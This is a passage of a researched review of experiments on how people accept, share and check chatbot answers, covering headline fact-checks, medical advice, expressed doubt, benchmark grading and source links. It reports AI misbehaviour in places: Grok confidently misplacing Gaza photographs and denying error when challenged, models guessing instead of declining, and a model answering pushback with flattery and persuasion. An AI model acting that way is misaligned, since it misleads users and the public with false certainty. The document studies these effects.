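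People using AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", and this effect is more likely to carry over to better models, though Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested it with an AI that is usually right. If it does carry over and the AI is right 95% of the time, people would give about 30 true answers and one or two false ones to the 32 questions per 100 that people in Study 3 left blank without AI. Most people would accept that trade for film trivia. But the false answers would fall on questions like the one about Monica's car, which someone without AI would have left blank. Someone with ChatGPT would say confidently that she rides a scooter.

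## News headlines checked by a chatbot: belief and sharing

Experiments with news headlines come closer to testing how people pass on claims than the film questions did, because some ask what people would share. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a chatbot's verdict on a headline changes what people believe and what they would post. Overall, the verdicts didn't help, and some did harm.

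### Forty headlines and ChatGPT 3.5

A representative sample of 2,159 Americans saw the same 40 real political news stories. Half the stories were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it on social media. DeVerna and colleagues separated the questions because asking people about accuracy can change what they are willing to share.

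Within each half, a control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, and a third could click a button to reveal it. The second and third groups knew that the fact-checks came from ChatGPT. A fourth group saw fact-checks written by people.

The researchers measured *discernment*, the percentage of true headlines that people accept minus the percentage of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower for belief and 0.4 points lower for sharing when people saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, but chance could explain both differences. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 points for sharing, mostly by making people more likely to accept true headlines.

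This is a poor comparison between human and machine fact-checkers, though. Each human fact-check opened with a definite, correct verdict, while ChatGPT was right about only 21 of the 40 headlines if "unsure" counts as wrong. The researchers also collected the human fact-check data at least a year later, at reviewers' request. A chatbot that gave 40 clear, correct verdicts might have done just as well.

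### Right, wrong and unsure verdicts

ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. It did much worse on the true ones, replying to most of them that the claim was possible but that it had no information. The table shows how each kind of verdict changed belief and sharing, in percentage points, among people who saw every fact-check.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
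|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | not significant | +11.1 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | not significant | not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 | not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| False | False | 18 | not significant | not significant |

The wrong verdicts made people disbelieve true news but didn't significantly change what they would share. The "unsure" verdicts on false headlines made people more willing to believe and share them. Steyvers and colleagues found that "not sure" made an answer less convincing, but in that case the chatbot was expressing uncertainty about its own answer. Here it was assessing somebody else's claim, and people may have taken "it is possible" as mild support. They would usually have been right to, since 13 of the 15 headlines this chatbot was unsure about were true.

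The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and all its significant effects come from sets of two, three or four headlines. With two other false headlines, the result might have been different. ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment could not test whether people share a falsehood because a chatbot has confirmed it, which is the question most relevant to understanding fabrications.

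### People who chose to look

About half of the people who could click to see fact-checks opened nearly all of them (37 of 40 on average), and the others opened 7 or 8. They were no more likely to open one for a false headline than for a true one.

Participants were 29 to 39 percentage points more willing to share the headlines they had looked up, depending on the headline and the verdict. They were also 29 points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false, which, taken at face value, means the warning increased belief.

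More likely, the people who clicked were different to begin with. Participants who were shown every fact-check, whether they wanted it or not, had no such increase in belief. The whole group offered the button, including those who didn't click, had almost the same discernment as the control group (0.3 points lower for belief and 0.7 for sharing). DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many people had made up their minds before they clicked, and wanted either to confirm their opinion or to see whether the AI was wrong. Some may have been more eager in general, including to share headlines. So the study offers no good evidence that looking something up makes people share more, but offering the button didn't improve what they shared either.

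### Newer chatbots

DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT in the experiment was "now outdated". Newer chatbots can search the web and are right about headlines much more often. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans discuss political headlines with chatbots built on GPT-5.1. Each participant rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, exchanged at least one message with a chatbot about each, and rated them again. The researchers gave the chatbots a left-wing or right-wing slant and restricted their news sources to match. Even so, the chatbots correctly labelled 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the slant and the type of headline.

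| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, Study 1 | Change in trust, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

These chatbots influenced people much more than the old one had. A wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a right verdict did good. People were harder to persuade of a falsehood, but a chatbot calling a false headline true still raised their trust in the headline by a quarter to half a point. The earlier experiment did not have this case.

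An inconclusive verdict lowered trust in false headlines, the opposite of what DeVerna and colleagues found, perhaps because of the wording. "Unverifiable", shown after a web search that participants could watch on screen, suggests that the search found no evidence, while the old ChatGPT only reported having no information.

No separate group re-rated the headlines without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from being asked twice. The chatbots' errors weren't random, and presumably fell on the more confusing headlines. The chatbot's political slant mattered surprisingly little, and people shifted toward its verdict even when its politics were far from their own.

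He and colleagues measured trust, not sharing. Of the newer experiments, *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) comes closest to measuring sharing. Hegemann recruited 1,450 Republicans for a simulated social media feed with posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Fact-check labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. Labels attributed to AI worked best, while those attributed to independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. "Engagement" covered reacting, reposting and commenting, so it included people who commented to object.

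Outside the laboratory, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks on the social network X between February and September 2025. Users sent them to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and to its competitor Perplexity, both of which reply publicly when tagged under a post. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In a later version of the analysis, cited in *Fact-check?* (2026), the model Grok-3 was even closer to the human rate (57.9% against 59.3%, on 188 posts). So part of the disagreement reflects how hard the posts were to judge. But someone who asks only one chatbot won't see when the other contradicts it. When both rated the same post, one called it true and the other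 false in 13.6% of cases.

Renault and colleagues also showed chatbot fact-checks to 1,592 Americans, whose beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. Given this and He and colleagues' results, DeVerna's null result probably doesn't hold for current chatbots. The finding that people also follow chatbots' wrong verdicts has held up.

### Inattention to accuracy

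A person can doubt a claim and share it anyway. The main explanation for why well-meaning people do this is that they often don't think about accuracy at the moment of sharing. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) set this out as a formula for the value, U, that someone expects from sharing a post x:

$$U(x) = -a_1\beta_F F(x) + \sum_{i=2}^{k} a_i\beta_i C_i(x)$$

F is how false the post is, and the C terms are its other qualities, such as being funny or flattering to one's party. Each β is how much the person cares about that quality. Each a is 1 if the person is thinking about that quality and 0 if not, and they can think about only a few at once. Suppose someone minds sharing a falsehood at a strength of 5 and enjoys sharing a joke at a strength of 2. For a funny, false post, U is −3 if they think about both qualities, so they don't share it. If they don't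 think about accuracy, U is +2 and they share it, though their values haven't changed.

People are often good at spotting false headlines when asked about accuracy, but a headline's truth has little influence on whether they say they would share it. According to MIT News, Pennycook and colleagues estimated in a 2021 *Nature* paper that, of the people who shared the study's false headlines, about 50% did so through inattention, 33% because they believed them, and 16% knowingly.

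If inattention is the cause, a reminder to think about accuracy should help. In the usual *accuracy prompt*, people judge whether one unrelated headline is accurate before they decide what to share. Pennycook and Rand report that this made people more discerning about what they shared, while asking how funny a headline was had no effect. They also sent a private message asking about the accuracy of a single headline to Twitter users who had shared articles from two misleading right-wing websites. Over the next 24 hours, these users shared news from more trustworthy sources.

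Researchers agree less about how much the prompts help. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* first reported that a single question nearly tripled discernment. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* describes a replication that found no effect in its first 701 participants. After more than doubling the sample, it found a small effect, with true and false headlines 0.14 standard deviations apart in the prompted group and 0.10 in the control group.

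Some of the disagreement is about which baseline to use for the percentage change. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, also by Pennycook and Rand (2022), pools all 20 experiments their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines from 0.341 to 0.309 and left willingness to share true ones about the same (0.396 and 0.404). Discernment, the gap between the two, rose by 72%, a large percentage because the gap was small to begin with. Sharing of false headlines fell by 10%, which is the better figure for judging how many falsehoods reach other people.

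The effect was smaller still in ordinary use. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) reports trials with 33 million Facebook users and about 76,000 Twitter users, in which reminders reduced misinformation sharing by 2.6% on Facebook and by 3.7 to 6.3% on Twitter. That reduction is worthwhile when reminders cost almost nothing, but most misinformation sharing continues.

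Researchers also disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on American conservatives. The two sides settled part of the dispute by analysing 21 experiments together. According to *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, the prompts improved Republicans' sharing in all 70 versions of the analysis, but worked significantly better on Democrats in half of them.

### When someone has already asked

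The inattention account fits people who repost a headline as they scroll past. It fits much less well when someone has asked a chatbot whether a claim is true, because that person is already thinking about accuracy. In the formula, a₁ is already 1, but the chatbot has given them the wrong idea of F. They belong with the 33% who share a falsehood because they believe it. Reminding them to care about the truth would do little unless it also made them question the chatbot's answer.

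DeVerna's results offer a rough test, because a fact-check under every headline is a constant reminder of accuracy and should have improved sharing even if people ignored the verdicts. It didn't, and the margin of error rules out an improvement of much more than 3 percentage points. The average prompt in the pooled experiments achieved slightly more than that, about 4 points on a comparable scale. The comparison is only suggestive, because the bad verdicts may have cancelled out a benefit from the reminder and the two sets of experiments asked about sharing in different ways.

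A second reason for doubt is that prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that looked least plausible, with a strong correlation of about 0.76. People who stop to think can reject only what they can recognise as false, and a fabrication such as a football match with a date and a competition, or a scooter in an Italian comedy, shows very few signs of being false.

Inattention could still matter for people who didn't ask about accuracy. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a speech may not think about whether an anecdote in it happened, and neither may someone who passes on another user's exchange with a chatbot think about whether it is true. In the film experiments, ten cents a question was enough to make people reject some of the AI's answers. None of the prompt experiments described here used a chatbot's answers, so it is unknown whether a reminder would have the same effect.

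### A photograph from Gaza

A public dispute in August 2025 showed what can happen when people check a claim with a chatbot that gets it wrong. On 2 August Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, took a picture of Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Her mother told AFP that Mariam had weighed 25 kilograms before the war and now weighed nine. The next day Aymeric Caron, a left-wing member of the French parliament, posted the photograph on X.

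Users asked Grok to verify the photograph. According to Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk’s AI Grok for ‘spreading fake news’* (2025), Grok identified it as a 2018 *New York Times* picture by Tyler Hicks of a starving Yemeni girl called Amal Hussain. AFP's own report, *Grok, is that Gaza?* by Orsini and Mahieddine, says that users shared this answer widely and that people accused Caron of spreading disinformation about the war. According to the same report, when users challenged Grok, it replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It later produced a correction, but the next day it again placed the photograph in Yemen.

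Asking a second chatbot might not have helped. AFP gave the photograph to Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, and got the same answer, Yemen, even though Mistral trains Le Chat partly on AFP's articles.

Grok had already made similar mistakes that summer. The American senator Bernie Sanders posted two photographs of a malnourished two-year-old in Gaza, and a user asked under the post what year they were from. Grok answered that they were taken in 2016 in a hospital in Yemen, but an Associated Press photographer had taken them in Gaza on 23 July 2025. According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), many users repeated Grok's claim in the replies to Sanders. The claim spread from there to Facebook and other platforms, according to *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok* (Atkinson, 2025). In another case, Grok said that an Associated Press photograph of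 a girl at a food kitchen in Gaza had been taken in Iraq in 2014. DW traced the photograph to the agency with a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture online and takes a few seconds.

The user who asked for the year may well have wanted to know it. The motives of those who repeated the answer are harder to judge. DW reports that many used it to argue that hunger in Gaza was less serious than people said, and some of them would probably have welcomed any reason to dismiss the pictures. But people can sincerely believe a claim they want to be true, and this answer looked like proof because it included a child's name, a year and a newspaper.

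Unlike West Midlands Police, these users had no reason to hide where the claim came from. On X the answer appeared under Grok's name, and they could cite it as a fact-check. Naming the chatbot seems to have helped the fabrication spread.

Nobody has counted how many people repeated these claims. The Gaza answers appeared under posts by well-known politicians during a bitter argument, but most of Grok's answers reach far fewer people. *Fact-check?* cites Bobek and colleagues' analysis of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, which found that its answers often reach only small audiences. Grok was still making this kind of error after that summer. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* describes a later case in which Grok also repeatedly labelled a real photograph of the fire as AI-generated.

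### Telling someone else

No published experiment appears to have asked participants to learn something from a chatbot and tell another person, then recorded whether they named the chatbot and how far the listener believed them. DeVerna's participants said whether they would share a headline, not whether they would repeat ChatGPT's answer about it. The court cases and the police inquiry include examples of people repeating AI answers, but they don't show how often this happens.

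The closest parallel to people retelling a chatbot's answer is the chain of AI rewrites in *Lost Before Translation*, in which each system had to share "the important parts" of a text with the next. People would also keep what seemed important, but they forget things, worry about looking foolish and know something about their listener, so their retellings could go wrong in quite different ways.

Slightly more evidence bears on how a listener might react to the chatbot's name. In Renault and colleagues' experiment, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew the checks came from Grok, but naming Perplexity caused no such split. Republicans in Hegemann's experiment paid more attention to a label attributed to AI than to one attributed to professional fact-checkers. So "Grok says so" might make one listener wary and reassure another. However, participants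 in both experiments read the fact-check themselves. Someone who hears it from a friend also has the friend's word for it, and may reasonably assume that the friend has checked.

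## Medical answers, expressed doubt and refusals to answer

A chatbot that may be wrong can say it isn't sure, decline to answer, or ask for more information first. Medical questions are a good test of whether these responses help, because a wrong answer can harm somebody and few people outside medicine can recognise one. In the best experiment, wording that expressed doubt made people somewhat less likely to accept wrong answers. Models that decline to answer when unsure give far fewer false answers, but they also withhold some right ones.

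### Inaccurate answers rated as highly as a doctor's

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors judged 56% of the AI answers accurate. The other 44% counted as inaccurate because most doctors rated them "maybe" or worse. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

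| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' in the first three rows. The inaccurate ones scored slightly higher than the doctors' in every row, but chance could explain those differences. People could partly tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones (d′ works out to about 0.5 in the first row), but they accepted nearly all of both.

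Preferring the AI's answers to the doctors' was understandable. The doctors' answers were brief forum replies, some full of typing errors, and six other doctors who judged both sets without knowing the source found them about equally accurate. Many of the "inaccurate" answers were also doubtful rather than plainly false. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the 44% is no guide to current models. People's readiness to accept a well-written error has probably changed less, since Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to make errors that were harder to spot.

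Cautious wording isn't always a useful warning. In one of the questions, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed", which a patient could easily take as mild encouragement.

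Good advice can also be lost in the exchange between a chatbot and its user. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used ten medical scenarios to test whether 1,298 people in the UK could identify the underlying condition and decide what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used another source. People with a chatbot did worse than the chatbot did alone, and Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment.

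The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Having the models express doubt could help only with the misleading answers, and hedging good advice might make users even less likely to take it.

### "I'm not sure, but it seems"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's expressed doubt changes what people do with its medical answers. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine whose answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

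One of these three groups saw the unaltered answers. In the second, half the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", instead of "Yes" or "No". In the third, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer was unchanged. The researchers chose at random which answers got the doubtful wording, so the wording did not indicate which ones were wrong.

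| | No AI | AI, no doubt | AI, first-person doubt | AI, impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4%* | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2%* | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 |
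| Minutes per question | 1.57* | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. First-person doubt raised accuracy by about nine percentage points and took no extra time overall. It also made people less willing to use the system, though they didn't think it less trustworthy. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has some reason to leave the doubt out.

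None of the differences for impersonal doubt was significant, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because only willingness to use the system differed significantly when they compared the two doubtful wordings directly. The pattern also reversed when they compared doubtful and plain answers within each group. Impersonal doubt significantly lowered agreement, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the fall for first-person doubt, from 79.5% to 73.4%, could have been chance.

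An exploratory analysis separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who got a question wrong when the AI was wrong gave the same answer as the AI.

| | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same answer by coincidence) | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI, no doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
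| First-person group, doubtful answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, doubtful answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Seeing the AI's wrong answer nearly doubled the share of people who gave it. When the AI expressed doubt, fewer people gave the wrong answer, but about half still did. Within each group, the doubtful wording did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect from doubt placed at random. Their d′, which measures this ability, stayed at about 1.3 in the first-person group and fell from 1.2 to 0.9 in the impersonal group.

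The first-person group was still better at this than the group that saw no doubt, whose d′ was about 0.8, most likely because doubt led people to check elsewhere. People in the first-person group said they had searched the web for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of those that didn't. They may have become more likely to check the answers without doubt too, since they accepted 56.4% of the wrong ones, compared with 67.0% in the group that never saw any doubt. The impersonal group showed no such effect, so this difference may have been chance.

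People without AI did best and were also the fastest. Among them, 92.9% searched the web, compared with 19.1% of those whose AI answers expressed no doubt. The AI was wrong half the time, so the comparison is unfair to AI in general, but it shows how much an available answer can reduce checking.

Stronger expressions of doubt might have had a larger effect. The trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I would answer it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". (All the published rates are multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 judgments.) In Kim's experiment, a very similar opening left agreement at 73%. This may be because Kim's participants then read a full paragraph, with links, that was as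 confident as before.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which management consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more its replies used flattery and other kinds of persuasion. A user who has noticed a reason to doubt an answer could stop doubting it after asking the chatbot about it.

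### Why models guess

Refusing to answer is a more thorough safeguard than hedging because it gives the user nothing false to pass on. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the way developers grade models makes refusals rare. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

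Under that grading, a guess can gain a point and can't lose one. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. As with the people who played for money on the film questions, answering then beats silence only if the probability p of being right is high enough:

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. The threshold rises to 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

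An invented example shows how this affects a ranking. Two models each have a 95% chance of being right on the same 40 of 100 questions and a 20% chance on the other 60. The first model answers everything and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The second answers only the 40 it is likely to get right, and gets 38 right and 2 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that always answers | Model that says "I don't know" to 60 |
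|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 38 |
| 1 | 0 | 36 |
| 3 | −100 | 32 |
| 9 | −400 | 20 |

The first model scores higher under the usual grading, although it gives 25 times as many false answers. Developers partly use these scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release, so over time they favor models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead. Even the more cautious model was wrong in more than half of the answers it gave, so users still had good reason to check them.

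In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer when it isn't. They tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 per question when the instructions mentioned the penalty, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But all four models remained overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below the zero it would have earned by declining every question.

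Users could in principle do the same by telling a chatbot how serious an error would be for them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely do this, so the default behaviour matters most.

### How often current models answer falsely or decline

The same experiment gives false-answer rates for the four models. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers conflict. They report scores with no penalty, which are the share of right answers, and scores with a penalty of 1 for each false answer, which are that share minus the share of false answers. The difference between the two scores is the false-answer rate. The table gives results per 100 questions when the instructions didn't mention scoring.

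| | Right | False | No answer | Right, with safeguard | False, with safeguard | No answer, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 declined the most, but the two gave nearly the same number of false answers, which accuracy scores alone would not show. Kalai and colleagues caution that they used default settings and did not design the test as a controlled comparison between models. The questions are also much harder than most of what people ask, so chatbots should be wrong less often in ordinary use.

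The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions on the AA-Omniscience benchmark correctly, a record at the time, but had a "hallucination rate" of nearly nine in ten. This rate measures how often the model gave a false answer instead of declining when it didn't answer correctly. It applies only to the remaining 43% of questions, so the model gave a little under 40 false answers per 100 questions. Despite its record score, GPT-5.5 still hardly ever declined to answer. Developers have released stronger models since, and their rates may be quite different.

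### What refusals and hedges cost

For every 100 questions, the safeguard in Kalai's experiment lost 3 to 13 right answers and prevented 10 to 32 false ones. With Gemini 3 Pro, it lost 10 right answers and prevented 19 false ones, which is worthwhile if a false answer does at least about half as much harm as a right one does good. A false drug dose or court citation easily does that much harm. The safeguard would not be worthwhile for someone who wants ideas to look into and will check them all anyway.

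Changing the instructions can recover some of the answers lost when a model declines. According to Kalai and colleagues, the smaller GPT-5 model, which often declined, became more accurate than o4-mini once both were told to make their best guess. Training can also change how often a model declines. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded models for saying "I don't know" when uncertain. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

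The benefit to users depends on what they do after a refusal. For a rough estimate from Kim's figures, suppose the AI had declined the four questions it got wrong, and people had then behaved like the group without AI. They would have got 88.5% right on the questions the AI answered and 64.7% on those it declined, or about 77% overall. The same averaging gives 61% for people who saw all the AI's answers with no doubt expressed, and 71% for people with no AI. This is a best case, because no model detects its own errors perfectly and nearly everyone without AI searched the web. Someone in a hurry might instead ask another chatbot and get a confident false answer.

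A chatbot that hedges still gives people its correct answers, but the hedge works only if they keep paying attention to it. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 5 are wrong, and expresses doubt about 20, including 4 of the 5. The doubt is useful because a doubtful answer is wrong 20% of the time and a plain one only about 1% of the time. But a user who checks all 20 doubtful answers finds that 16 were fine. After a few weeks of that, many people would presumably stop checking. Kim's participants answered eight questions in a single session, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. A few already had a cynical explanation for the doubt. One thought its purpose was "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong".

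Expressing doubt is even less useful when the doubt doesn't track error. If the same chatbot had hedged 20 answers at random, 19 of them would have been right on average, and it would be sensible to ignore the hedge. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' expressions of confidence and doubt matched their accuracy poorly. Steyvers's rule for matching wording to a model's internal confidence is one remedy, but it needs a good enough measure of the model's uncertainty. In the 2026 puzzle experiment with a "helper" and a "worker", hedges based on such a measure mostly led people to reject correct moves.

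### Questions before the answer

Since Bean's participants often left out important information, a chatbot that asked for it might give better advice. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a less obvious effect of clarifying questions on users in *Is That Clear?*, using everyday decisions instead of medical ones. Each of 180 people worked through three scenarios, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two questions about their preferences before getting a recommendation, and the other half got one straight away.

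Two of each person's three recommendations broke a stated requirement. In the lock scenario, for example, the user needed the lock installed within a week, but the faulty recommendation involved a two-week delivery. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the error by comparing the recommendation with them.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
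| Faulty recommendation accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences are significant. The questions increased people's willingness to accept right and wrong recommendations by about the same amount. They did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the assistant, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

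People were especially likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with an error there, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Someone who says they would rather install the lock themselves and then reads a plan for self-installation may not go back to check the deadline, because the plan fits what they have just said. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the exchange or the personalised text was responsible, because everyone who was asked questions also received personalised text.

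The researchers assembled the recommendations from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance, and they planted the errors themselves, so the questions could not have prevented any. In real use, the questions might prevent many errors, especially in medicine, where the right advice depends on symptoms the user may not think to mention. They are much less likely to prevent fabrications, because a model cannot learn whether a court case exists from what a user says about their own needs. People may not catch those errors afterwards either. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one recommendation that broke a requirement and another that contained a factual error contradicting its source. Six found the broken requirement, and one found the factual error.

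## Source links, uncertainty marks and warnings

Designers can alert people to possible errors through a chatbot's wording, or by adding features such as source links, colouring on doubtful words or a warning under the answer. Source links have worked best in experiments. People who saw them followed fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones, although most never opened a link. Some features meant to make people more careful instead increased agreement with the AI or discouraged checking.

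### Explanations and links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations and links in the same experiment. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered every question, and half its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The researchers let participants open the links but told them not to search the web themselves.

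| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Minutes spent, right answers | Minutes spent, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

When people saw an answer without an explanation or links, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Links made them follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart, rose from about −0.3, which is worse than guessing, to 0.15, which is slightly better.

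Most chatbots explain their answers unprompted, so the more realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with links. Adding links to an explanation lowered the share of wrong answers that people followed by only 6 percentage points. Explanations also seem to leave people feeling they have heard enough. Without links, people wanted to ask a follow-up question after 65.3% of the wrong answers that had no explanation and 27.6% of those that had one.

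A chatbot could give arguments both for and against its answer. In the entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, this seemed to help most on problems that participants thought they might solve with more time. On those problems, 35.7% of the answers participants accepted were wrong when they saw arguments on both sides, compared with 51.0% when they saw only the answer. The groups were small, so these figures are rough.

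Explanations sometimes reveal an error by accident. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One began with the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People followed the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with a consistent explanation and 73.2% for wrong answers with no explanation, so the contradiction roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect. The researchers didn't plan these contradictions, and with only three of them, something else about the questions could explain the difference.

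### What people do with a link

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one link for each of the four answers that had links. Overall, participants opened a link for about a quarter of these answers, and did so no more often when the answer was wrong.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| No links available | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| Links available, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% |
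| At least one link opened | 81.7% | 63.0% |

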